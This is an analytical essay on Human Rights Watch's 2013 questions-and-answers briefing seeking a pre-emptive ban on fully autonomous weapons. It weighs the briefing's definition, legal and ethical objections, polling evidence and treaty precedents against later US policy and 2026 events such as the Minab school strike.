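# Human Rights Watch's 2013 Questions and Answers on Fully Autonomous Weapons and the Call for a Ban

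## What the briefing is and which weapons it means

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Fully Autonomous Weapons: Questions and Answers*, a ten-page briefing, on 21 October 2013. They asked states to adopt a treaty banning weapons that could select and fire on targets without human intervention. They believed no such weapon existed yet and wanted the ban in place before anyone built one.

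The briefing appeared six months after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013, and it never mentions that coalition. The two publishers had issued a review of the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons that April.

The same two bodies wrote the briefing to summarize, clarify and expand on parts of Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report they released in November 2012 on the technology, the legal objections and the case for a prohibition. They don't name an audience, but the plain questions, answers of a few paragraphs and six footnotes suit officials, journalists and campaigners who were unlikely to read the report.

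The first six of the briefing's eleven questions are about the weapons: why they are a pressing issue, what benefits they might bring, why states should prohibit them anyway, whether they could comply with the law that protects civilians, what other legal concerns they raise, and who would be responsible for their unlawful acts. The other five are about the proposed ban: what a new treaty would add to existing law, why the weapons should be banned rather than regulated, why the ban should come in advance, which weapons it would cover, and whether it would stop all work on autonomous robots.

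International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, consists of the treaties and custom that limit how wars may be fought. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. The CCW later became the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons.

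### The definition

The briefing's tenth question is which weapons the ban would cover, and every other answer depends on this one. It defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that could "select and fire on targets without human intervention". Elsewhere the text uses "engage", the military word for attacking a target, instead of "fire on". To select a target is to choose which object to attack out of all those within reach. A homing missile, for example, steers itself towards an aircraft that a pilot has chosen. Because the definition requires both selecting and firing, it excludes weapons that only home in on a target and weapons that only propose targets for a person to approve.

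"Without human intervention" cannot be literal, since somebody arms and launches every weapon. The Defense Department's definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out in 2012, is more precise. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This wording limits the condition to the period between activation and firing. Human Rights Watch and the clinic evidently mean the same period but don't state it.

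*Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons by the part a person plays. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts with no human input. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (April 2013) uses "fully autonomous" for this last group and also for weapons that have a human on the loop in name, but with supervision so limited that the person is effectively out of it.

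If a nominal veto were enough to exempt a weapon, a military could escape the ban by adding an operator with little real control. Human Rights Watch's earlier report *Losing Humanity* discusses the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, its operator has half a second to veto a shot, and few operators will overrule the machine because they believe its judgment is better than theirs. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to keep trusting an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. The report also covers tests in which one person with a laptop and a radio commanded a swarm of aircraft. Many experts doubted that anyone could really oversee dozens or hundreds of them.

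The extension makes sense, but it turns a yes-or-no test into a matter of degree, which depends on how many seconds an operator needs and how many weapons one person can watch. In the April review, Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons would satisfy the Pentagon, and admitted that the right level of human judgment was hard to determine at that stage. The briefing reports the view of some experts, including Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, that a human override must be "meaningful" to take a weapon outside the ban, but it gives no way to measure whether an override is meaningful.

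The briefing treats missile defences separately, using the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between "automatic" and "autonomous" robots. An automatic robot follows a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, such as a robot arm painting a car, which is Sharkey's example. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in an open, unstructured environment and adjusts to what its sensors pick up. The difference lies largely in the surroundings. Few things in the sky over a base move like an incoming rocket, whereas a street is full of people and vehicles that may or may not be targets. The briefing adds that missile defences pose less danger to civilians because they are defensive, target materiel, and sometimes allow an override.

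This exemption is hard to reconcile with the rule on nominal supervision. If half a second is too short for real oversight, the C-RAM is effectively an out-of-the-loop weapon by the publishers' own test, and only its targets and surroundings exempt it. Neither reason is entirely secure. *Losing Humanity* itself records that a successful interception over a populated area can shower people with shrapnel, and that the Phalanx, the naval gun from which the C-RAM derives, also fires at threatening aircraft and, in later models, at helicopters and small gunboats, which are materiel targets with people inside.

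Perhaps for this reason, the two publishers grew more cautious over the year. In April they did not envision that the prohibition would cover such defences. By October they wrote only that the systems "may be better classified" as automatic, and that treaty drafters would have to settle both this and the meaning of "human intervention". They held that it was too early to say which weapons the ban would cover, and that states usually agree on definitions at the end of a negotiation, as they did for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. This is sound negotiating practice, but it means a government cannot tell what it is being asked to give up. The definition was still unsettled in October 2026, when Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon advisers, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that negotiators in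 Geneva had only recently agreed how to characterize the weapons and had not yet defined them.

### Four test cases

With a remotely piloted drone of the kind the United States flew over Afghanistan, a person watches the video feed, picks the target and gives the order to fire. Because a human is in the loop, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The briefing expressly excludes such weapons from the ban.

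Systems that shoot down rockets differ in how much they leave to the operator. Israel's Iron Dome keeps a human in the loop by sending a recommendation to an operator, who must give the command to fire almost at once. The operator of Germany's Mantis only has to monitor it. The US Navy says the Phalanx can search for, track and engage targets and assess the kill by itself. Read literally, the briefing's definition covers a Phalanx running in that way. The briefing says only that it "may" be "automatic", the label that would exclude it. The Pentagon's categories are similarly unclear, and the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the C-RAM as an example of a weapon that fits several official definitions, depending on its operating mode.

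The Israeli Harpy is even harder to classify. It is a loitering munition that flies by itself to a patrol area, searches for hostile radar signals and destroys the source with an explosive warhead, without anyone choosing the particular radar. It seems to meet every part of the definition, and the exemption for missile defences hardly applies to a mobile, offensive weapon. Yet *Losing Humanity* lists the Harpy among the "precursors", which it places short of full autonomy because humans still control the decision to use lethal force. That is true of the Harpy only if launching it counts as the decision. But launching could then count as the decision for any weapon that a person sends out, which would leave the category of fully autonomous weapons empty. The statement that such weapons do not exist yet depends partly on this classification.

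An earlier Council on Foreign Relations article, written before the Pentagon revised its policy in 2023, draws a clearer line. It counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and pursues a target independently. This excludes a munition that waits for the right moment to hit something a person has already designated, but includes the Harpy, which finds its own radar targets.

A drone's operator might mark a vehicle as the target just before jamming cuts the radio link, leaving the onboard software to track the vehicle and complete the attack. Under the briefing's definition, the drone is not a fully autonomous weapon, because a human selected the target. The same is true of a fire-and-forget missile. But nobody can call off the drone if a bus pulls up alongside the vehicle. Jamming has given militaries a strong reason to want this capability. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote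 the US policy argued in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons, since electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

Who selects the target is no longer settled once the software loses sight of it and has to find it again. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, which raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Deciding that a particular tank was part of the formation is selecting a target, and the briefing has no rule for this case.

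### The Pentagon's directive

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* and eleven months before the briefing. It was the first policy on autonomous weapons that any country announced. According to the briefing, the directive requires keeping humans in the loop for any decision to use lethal force for up to ten years, but the directive's text supports little of that.

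The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires that all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than a human in the loop. Some uses can then go through the ordinary approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons may apply any kind of force. If they ride on an unmanned platform and lose communications, they must not select new targets for themselves, a rule that lets the jammed drone finish its attack but not look for another victim.
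- Human-supervised autonomous weapons may select and engage targets, though not human beings, to defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack. Here the human is on the loop.
- Autonomous weapons may apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel.

Everything else needs approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development starts and again before the weapon enters service. A new American weapon like the Harpy would seem to need these approvals. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive any condition of this review except the legal one.

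The directive therefore allowed a lethal weapon with no human in the loop from the start, if enough officials signed off. Officials have themselves obscured this. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary*, a 2024 article in Providence, criticizes Pentagon speakers for reassuring audiences that a human will always be in the loop when this has never been the policy. Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities in January 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch and the clinic knew about the exceptions, since their April review describes them at length and calls the directive "in effect a moratorium" with possible waivers. The October briefing left out that qualification and so overstated how far the United States had bound itself.

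The "ten years" was only the lifespan of a policy document, though the briefing suggests it was more than that. The April review explains that the department had to reissue, cancel or recertify the original directive within five years, or it would expire on 21 November 2022. No one had promised to abstain from anything until then. The version with the administrative changes of May 2017 has no expiry clause, and the directive was still in force when it was replaced in January 2023.

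The replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. It widened the exemptions from senior review, so supervised weapons may now also defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, or protect a base from elsewhere on a network, without that review. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some added design constraints and review requirements but objected to the changes in definitions and terms.

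In 2026 the definitions became a public dispute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, after the company refused to drop contract safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Horowitz and Kahn think the rupture arose partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meant something different by "fully autonomous weapons" than the Pentagon means by "autonomous weapon systems". They would ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous.

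On 5 June President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how a hurried rewrite would guard against friendly fire and civilian harm. Tan advises keeping the existing terms but defining them more precisely, above all the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack, because the directive does not make clear how tightly a commander must limit such a group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under that approach, a drone fired by a human might no longer be easy to classify if software had found and ranked the targets.

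The 90 days ran out in early September, and it is uncertain whether the Pentagon met the deadline. By law it must notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans to have a new command for unmanned and autonomous systems working by October 2027, but does not mention a revised directive.

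## The legal and ethical objections to the weapons

Human Rights Watch and the clinic first list the benefits that proponents expect from the weapons. Armies would lose fewer soldiers. The machines could find and hit targets faster and more precisely than people can. They would feel no pain, hunger, exhaustion, fear or anger, and have no urge to shoot first in self-defence. The publishers don't deny that these benefits are possible, but they answer that weapons under remote human control could provide many of them. Those weapons also keep soldiers out of danger and process data quickly, while a person still brings judgment and compassion to the decision to kill.

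Remotely controlled weapons can also protect soldiers, since a drone's pilot can sit on another continent. But they are slower than autonomous weapons because a person must approve every shot, and they fail where jamming cuts the radio link. Questions and Answers on Fully Autonomous Weapons also argues that saving soldiers, though laudable, does not justify weapons that would shift the danger onto civilians.

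### Distinction

Fighters are easiest to tell from civilians when they wear uniforms, and many no longer do. The briefing argues that a soldier at close quarters must then judge people by their intentions, and that one important way to recognize intentions is to relate to a person's emotional state. Programming a robot to do this would be difficult and perhaps impossible. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), which answers twelve criticisms of the proposed ban, lists tone of voice, facial expressions and body language as the relevant clues.

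The document quotes several critics, including Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the laws of war who published a reply to *Losing Humanity* in 2013. With Jeffrey Thurnher, a military lawyer, Schmitt complained that advocates of a ban "fail to take account of likely developments" in the technology. Schmitt also observed that "not every battlespace contains civilians". A weapon that hunts submarines, for instance, does not have to read people's expressions to tell whether they are civilians.

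The publishers answered that defenders of cluster munitions used to make the same point about targets in empty deserts, but that armies then used the munitions widely in populated areas. This history is a reason to distrust promises of restraint, but it doesn't refute Schmitt's legal point that a weapon with some lawful uses is not unlawful in itself.

Even in towns, the argument about emotions applies to fewer attacks than it seems to. Bomber crews and drone operators rarely see a face or hear a voice. They judge people by conduct, such as carrying a rifle or burying something beside a road, and a machine might learn to recognize conduct without understanding emotions. The objection is strongest at close range, where a soldier has to recognize that someone is wounded or trying to surrender. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology and a leading defender of research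 on such weapons, wrote in 2009 that "daunting problems" remained. The two sides disagreed about whether engineers could solve them.

### Proportionality

Suppose an autonomous drone finds a rocket launcher parked beside a house. Its software estimates an 80 percent chance that a family of four is inside, and a 25 percent chance that the blast would kill any given person there. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.8 × 4 × 0.25, or 0.8.

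The drone must also estimate the military advantage of destroying the launcher. The advantage is large if the crew is about to fire on troops crossing a bridge, but it may be close to nothing if a ceasefire begins in an hour, and the drone's cameras would show the same yard in both cases. Someone must then decide whether 0.8 expected deaths is excessive relative to that advantage. No treaty sets a ratio between the two, so lawyers generally ask whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack.

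Schmitt was confident that programmers could teach a machine to estimate the harm to civilians. Schmitt thought machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future, though they might in theory. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two law professors who oppose a ban, acknowledged that weighing the harm against the advantage is partly an ethical question.

Schmitt and Thurnher answer that a human can make the subjective judgments earlier, when deciding to launch the weapon. Human Rights Watch and the clinic reply that a decision to deploy is not a decision to attack, because circumstances change in between. How much this matters depends on the mission. A commander can foresee most of what a drone will encounter during ten minutes over a familiar valley, but not during a week-long patrol, and may be unable to send it new instructions if a ceasefire begins.

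The briefing also argues that no one could program a robot for an infinite number of possible situations. This argument is weak as stated, because a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the rules of addition do, and soldiers also go to war with finite training. It has some force against software whose programmers must specify in advance what to do in each kind of situation. But developers of modern AI systems train a model on examples, and the model extends what it has learned to cases that nobody listed.

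Learning from examples brings a different problem, because a trained model can fail unexpectedly on a case unlike its examples, and no test can cover every possible case. Good examples of proportionality judgments would also be hard to collect, since experienced commanders may disagree about the right answer. A ban sought by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, fits this problem better. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, it would cover autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

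The remaining objection is that the law itself requires human judgment. Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur, called the judgment "distinctively human", and the Red Cross commentary on the rule refers to common sense and good faith. Lawyers have not settled whether the rule requires only reasonable results, which a machine could achieve by deciding as well as good commanders do, or requires a responsible person to do the weighing, in which case no degree of accuracy would be enough.

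### Compassion

The briefing argues that compassion can keep soldiers from killing civilians even when their commanders order it, and that a robot would have none. Arkin argues that a robot's lack of emotion would instead help protect civilians, because it would not attack them out of fear or anger. Human Rights Watch and the clinic grant that this argument has "some merit".

The My Lai massacre of March 1968 supports arguments both for and against autonomous weapons. American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of survivors and got the survivors out. Robots that reliably followed the laws of war would not have carried out the massacre, but if robots had been ordered to kill the villagers, none of them would have intervened as Thompson did.

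*Advancing the Debate* cites S.L.A. Marshall as evidence that restraint is common. Marshall, an American officer, concluded from interviews that only 15 to 20 percent of US troops in the Second World War usually fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned how he arrived at this figure. Even if the figure is right, it describes firing at enemy soldiers, and the paper simply assumes that soldiers are more reluctant to kill civilians. Neither side has counted how often soldiers spare civilians out of compassion or kill them out of fear or anger.

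A dictator who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers to do it, and they may refuse. The briefing argues that fully autonomous weapons would remove this check. Arkin's proposal to build the laws of war into a robot's control software would not restore it, because a repressive government could, as the briefing points out, turn the software off.

### The Martens Clause and public opinion

The briefing quotes the Martens Clause from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and urges states to consider public attitudes when applying its test of public conscience. Schmitt and Thurnher treat the clause as a failsafe for rare gaps in the law, and think it exceptionally unlikely that an autonomous weapon would violate it without also breaking some other rule. Human Rights Watch and the clinic reply that such a gap exists because no treaty deals specifically with these weapons. They add that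 the clause strongly influenced the talks on blinding lasers. Jurists disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides how other rules are interpreted.

The briefing's evidence on public conscience comes mainly from one survey, which Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, published in June 2013. The briefing reports that 68 percent of Americans with a view opposed the trend towards these weapons and 32 percent favoured it. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) gives the full results. Of the 1,000 people YouGov surveyed in May, 55 percent were opposed, 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were not sure. Without the unsure, opposition is 55 out of 81, or 68 percent, so the briefing's arithmetic is right, but readers who see only that figure may not realize that nearly a fifth of the sample had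 no opinion. A footnote in the briefing says that many of the unsure preferred caution, and Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) prints several of their comments, including "I don't know enough about this subject to have a fully formed opinion."

The briefing also reports that 73 percent of active-duty personnel were opposed. The survey's 3.6-point margin of error applies to the whole sample. Active-duty troops make up less than one percent of American adults, so unless YouGov recruited extra service members, this figure comes from a handful of people.

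Carpenter also asked people for their reasons. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, while opponents worried about foreign civilians and moral responsibility. In Good Authority, a political science publication, Carpenter reported no evidence that Americans believed Arkin's main argument, that robots would commit fewer war crimes.

In a 2016 experiment, Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firm public opposition to the weapons was. Some respondents got a neutral question, while others first read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

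In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that the experiment offered only favourable scenarios, in which no robots malfunctioned or killed civilians. Carpenter argued that it measured when people set their moral concerns aside, which a conscience is supposed to resist. Horowitz answered that Carpenter had already shown opposition to the weapons in general, so the useful test was whether that opposition would survive arguments in their favour.

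Carpenter is right that a neutral question measures conscience better. But governments will decide about these weapons under pressure from rivals, and Horowitz's finding holds in that situation. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. Support rose to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them.

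Advocates of restrictions have paid for several of the later polls. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the 28-country survey in Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI rules, published the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult carried out during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The surveys are worded differently, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

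| Survey | Conducted for | Against | For | Unsure | Against, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, US, 2013 | University research | 55% | 26% | 18% | 68% |
| Horowitz, US, 2016, neutral question | University research | 48% | 38% | 15% | 56% |
| Ipsos, 28 countries, 2020–21 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | 61% | 21% | 17% | 74% |
| ARI, US, March 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 57% | 29% | 14% | 66% |

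In the most lopsided poll result, 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Dynata carried out the poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. The figure is weak evidence of support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because controlling AI weapons is a much milder proposal. Løvold's newsletter is a publication of Lex International, which commissioned an Ipsos poll on autonomous weapons in 2024.

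*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch 2026) provides better evidence, from an academic survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Of the six military uses of AI it covered, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, though there was no general opposition to military AI. Public unease about machines that kill on their own is therefore well established, but not that it amounts to a "dictate of public conscience" in the legal sense.

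### Accountability

The briefing supports holding people responsible for war crimes because punishment deters others and shows victims that someone recognizes the wrong done to them. According to the briefing, finding the responsible person "could prove difficult" when a robot acts on its own. By May 2014 the two publishers were calling the accountability gap "potentially insurmountable".

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a person still decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. An operator who sends a weapon that can't recognize civilians into a crowded district commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. *Advancing the Debate* accepts that the law can hold people responsible if they knowingly misuse a weapon or design it to commit crimes. The dispute is over cases in which a weapon passed its tests and was used in a suitable place but still killed civilians.

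If a fully autonomous weapon acts unlawfully because of a malfunction, its operator intended no crime. Commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A commander could hardly foresee a malfunction that the tests had missed, and cannot punish a machine. The programmers may not have foreseen it either. The philosopher Robert Sparrow compared blaming them to holding parents responsible for the actions of children who have left home.

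Victims could sue the manufacturer, but Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) explains why such a suit would probably fail in the United States. A contractor is immune from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. American courts have also held that contractors owe no duty of care to the people the military directs force against. One court applied this rule to the victims of an Iranian airliner that US forces shot down by mistake.

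The state, by contrast, is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever weapons they use, and *Shaking the Foundations* itself notes that states must provide many forms of reparation. The accountability gap is therefore limited to punishing individuals and suing companies, and autonomy is only part of its cause. A pilot who bombs a wedding after an honest and reasonable mistake usually commits no crime, and the contractors' immunity also covers ordinary weapons. Autonomous weapons would widen the gap because more fatal errors would arise in software, where no one person made the decision. Legislators could narrow it by making commanders or companies liable without proof of fault, but a commander might then go to prison for an error that nobody could have foreseen.

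### The dignity of the person attacked

The briefing states that a human being should make any decision to use lethal force against another, but it does not base this principle, or any of its five objections, on the dignity of the person attacked. It connects dignity only with victims who see a wrongdoer punished.

In *Shaking the Foundations*, Human Rights Watch and the clinic added the argument that letting a machine decide to kill fails to respect the victim's worth, because a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means. Heyns had written in 2013 that a human being must make the decision and bear the moral burden of each death. This objection would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than any soldier.

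A landmine or an artillery shell understands nothing either, and it may kill someone whom nobody had thought about individually. A defender of the argument can reply that somebody at least chose where and when to fire the shell. But somebody also chooses to launch an autonomous weapon, so the argument needs an account of how specific the human choice must be.

Survey results differ on how much the public shares this concern. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 66 percent of opponents in the campaign's Ipsos poll said the weapons would cross a moral line, and 53 percent said they would be unaccountable. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes depended heavily on whether the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones, but found only limited evidence that concern about dignity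 mattered.

### Human judgment at Minab

The briefing's case for remote control assumes that a human who makes the final decision will use judgment. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven, a Palantir system that American forces use to find targets, had reportedly recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final call. If he is right, the proposed ban would not have covered the strike, because the weapon was not fully autonomous.

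The site had once been military. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on coverage in the American press, says satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no link to the main military database. Officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

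If these accounts are right, a person made the decision without a crucial fact, partly because people trusted software to check for it. That weakens the briefing's assumption, because a human decision involves little judgment when nobody has checked the information behind it. But it doesn't help the case for full autonomy, because an autonomous weapon with the same database would have had the same wrong target. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

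Human control hasn't brought quick accountability either. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March, and investigators then began interviewing the service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon still hadn't published the findings in late October. Central Command has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and, as The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

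## Why the briefing asks for a ban, and for one in advance

Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued against three positions that someone could hold even after accepting every objection to fully autonomous weapons: that states don't need a new treaty, that a treaty should limit the weapons rather than ban them, and that a ban should wait until engineers know what the weapons can do. They answered each in a few paragraphs, and some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

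### What a treaty would add to existing law

The laws of war mostly govern how armies use weapons, but a treaty could also prohibit their production and transfer. Human Rights Watch and the clinic also wanted a treaty to replace separate national judgments with one rule, which would help the lawyers who review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. States review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol but also carries out reviews.

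Existing law already forbids attacks that fail to spare civilians as it requires, so opponents reply that a treaty is unnecessary. But this leaves the decision about a particular weapon to the government that wants it. The US Army's work on lasers shows the risk. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995), by the military analyst William Arkin (not the roboticist Ronald Arkin), reports that Army lawyers had decided lasers could cause blindness without breaking the rule against unnecessary suffering. By the end of 1995, states had agreed to ban lasers designed to blind. Sweden thought such lasers were already illegal, but argued in 1994 that "a general principle does not suffice" to settle whether a particular weapon is lawful, according to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015).

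Until states agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, a treaty banning them would be less help to the lawyers who review weapons. A lawyer reviewing a drone would no longer have to decide whether its software can judge proportionality, but would have to decide whether its operator has enough control to take it outside the ban. The treaty was supposed to make such case-by-case judgments unnecessary.

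In *Advancing the Debate*, Human Rights Watch and the clinic added that a treaty could make anyone who broke the ban responsible for what the weapon did. This would narrow the accountability gap, because prosecutors would have to prove only that a commander used a banned weapon, not that the commander foresaw what it would do.

### A ban or limits on use

If a treaty allowed fully autonomous weapons only in certain places or for certain purposes, monitors would have to investigate each attack and argue over, for example, what counts as a populated area. A ban would avoid these disputes by making any use illegal. Human Rights Watch and the clinic also feared that states that usually respect the law would misuse permitted weapons, and that repressive governments and armed groups would acquire them and ignore the limits. The weapons would especially appeal to rulers whose soldiers might refuse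 to fire on a crowd.

But a clear rule can be hard to enforce. The same drone can follow a pilot's commands on one flight and its own software on the next. An investigator can tell from a crater whether a strike hit a town, but not whether a person or a program chose the target. A rule about populated areas would therefore be easier to check than a ban, though vaguer. The ban would do more good before the weapons are used, because states that joined it could not openly buy them, train with them or sell them abroad.

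The fear that the weapons will spread also counts both for and against a ban. *Precedent for Preemption* quotes a 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics experts warned that the weapons would need no costly or rare materials and would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". That is a good reason to want them gone, but unlike nuclear weapons, they would have no scarce ingredient for inspectors to control.

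States have tried both approaches on landmines, which allows a rough comparison. A 1996 CCW protocol restricts antipersonnel mines, mainly by requiring armies to fence and guard them or to use mines that destroy themselves. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons took Ottawa as their model, while *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws on the 1996 rules to argue for regulation. The ban set a higher standard for its members, but the United States, Russia and China, which have some of the largest armies, accepted only the 1996 rules. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the ban because of the threat from Russia.

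### Anderson and Waxman's alternative

Anderson and Waxman made the fullest case against a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), published six months before the briefing. They argued that weapons would become autonomous in such small steps that nobody could say where a ban should begin. They imagined a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it looks for enemy weapons and needs a soldier's permission to fire. A later version fires unless the soldier objects. A still later one needs permission only when expected civilian harm exceeds a set level. The army might then cut the radio link altogether because of jamming.

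Anderson and Waxman also expected a ban to fail because the states most likely to build the weapons would be the least willing to give them up, and because much of the technology has civilian uses, which makes cheating hard to detect. They argued that a ban on development might prevent weapons that would have spared civilians, and that nobody would know what had been lost. They thought even a treaty regulating the weapons would be premature, because technical change would soon make detailed rules obsolete.

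Anderson and Waxman proposed that the United States apply Article 36 reviews strictly, work out standards for its own programmes and discuss them with other governments until common expectations formed. They wrote that "autonomous and unlawful is easy" and expected somebody, perhaps in China or Russia, to sell a robot that shot at anyone firing a gun, without regard for bystanders. Shared standards would make such a robot diplomatically harder to sell, but only if governments disclosed something about their weapons, so Anderson and Waxman urged the United States to resist its habit of secrecy.

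Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied in 2014 that this was the unrealistic approach. They argued that governments would not open their military programmes to discussion, that non-binding standards would not restrain them in wartime, and that the weapons would be in service before any consensus formed. To show that a ban was feasible, they pointed out that opponents had also called the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions impossible, and that 107 states then adopted the cluster munitions convention. That precedent shows that a treaty is possible, but it doesn't settle Anderson and Waxman's question of whether one would restrain the armies most likely to build autonomous weapons.

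Each side was largely right about the weakness of the other's plan. Anderson and Waxman predicted that states would be unable to agree on what to prohibit, and in October 2026 negotiators still had no definition. Their own approach has also been tried. In 2023 the United States issued a non-binding declaration on military AI, which more than fifty states endorsed but Russia and China did not.

### The precedent of blinding lasers

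The briefing cites only one ban made in advance, the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland had proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to Louise Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC then held four meetings of experts on the weapons between 1989 and 1991, but many governments remained indifferent.

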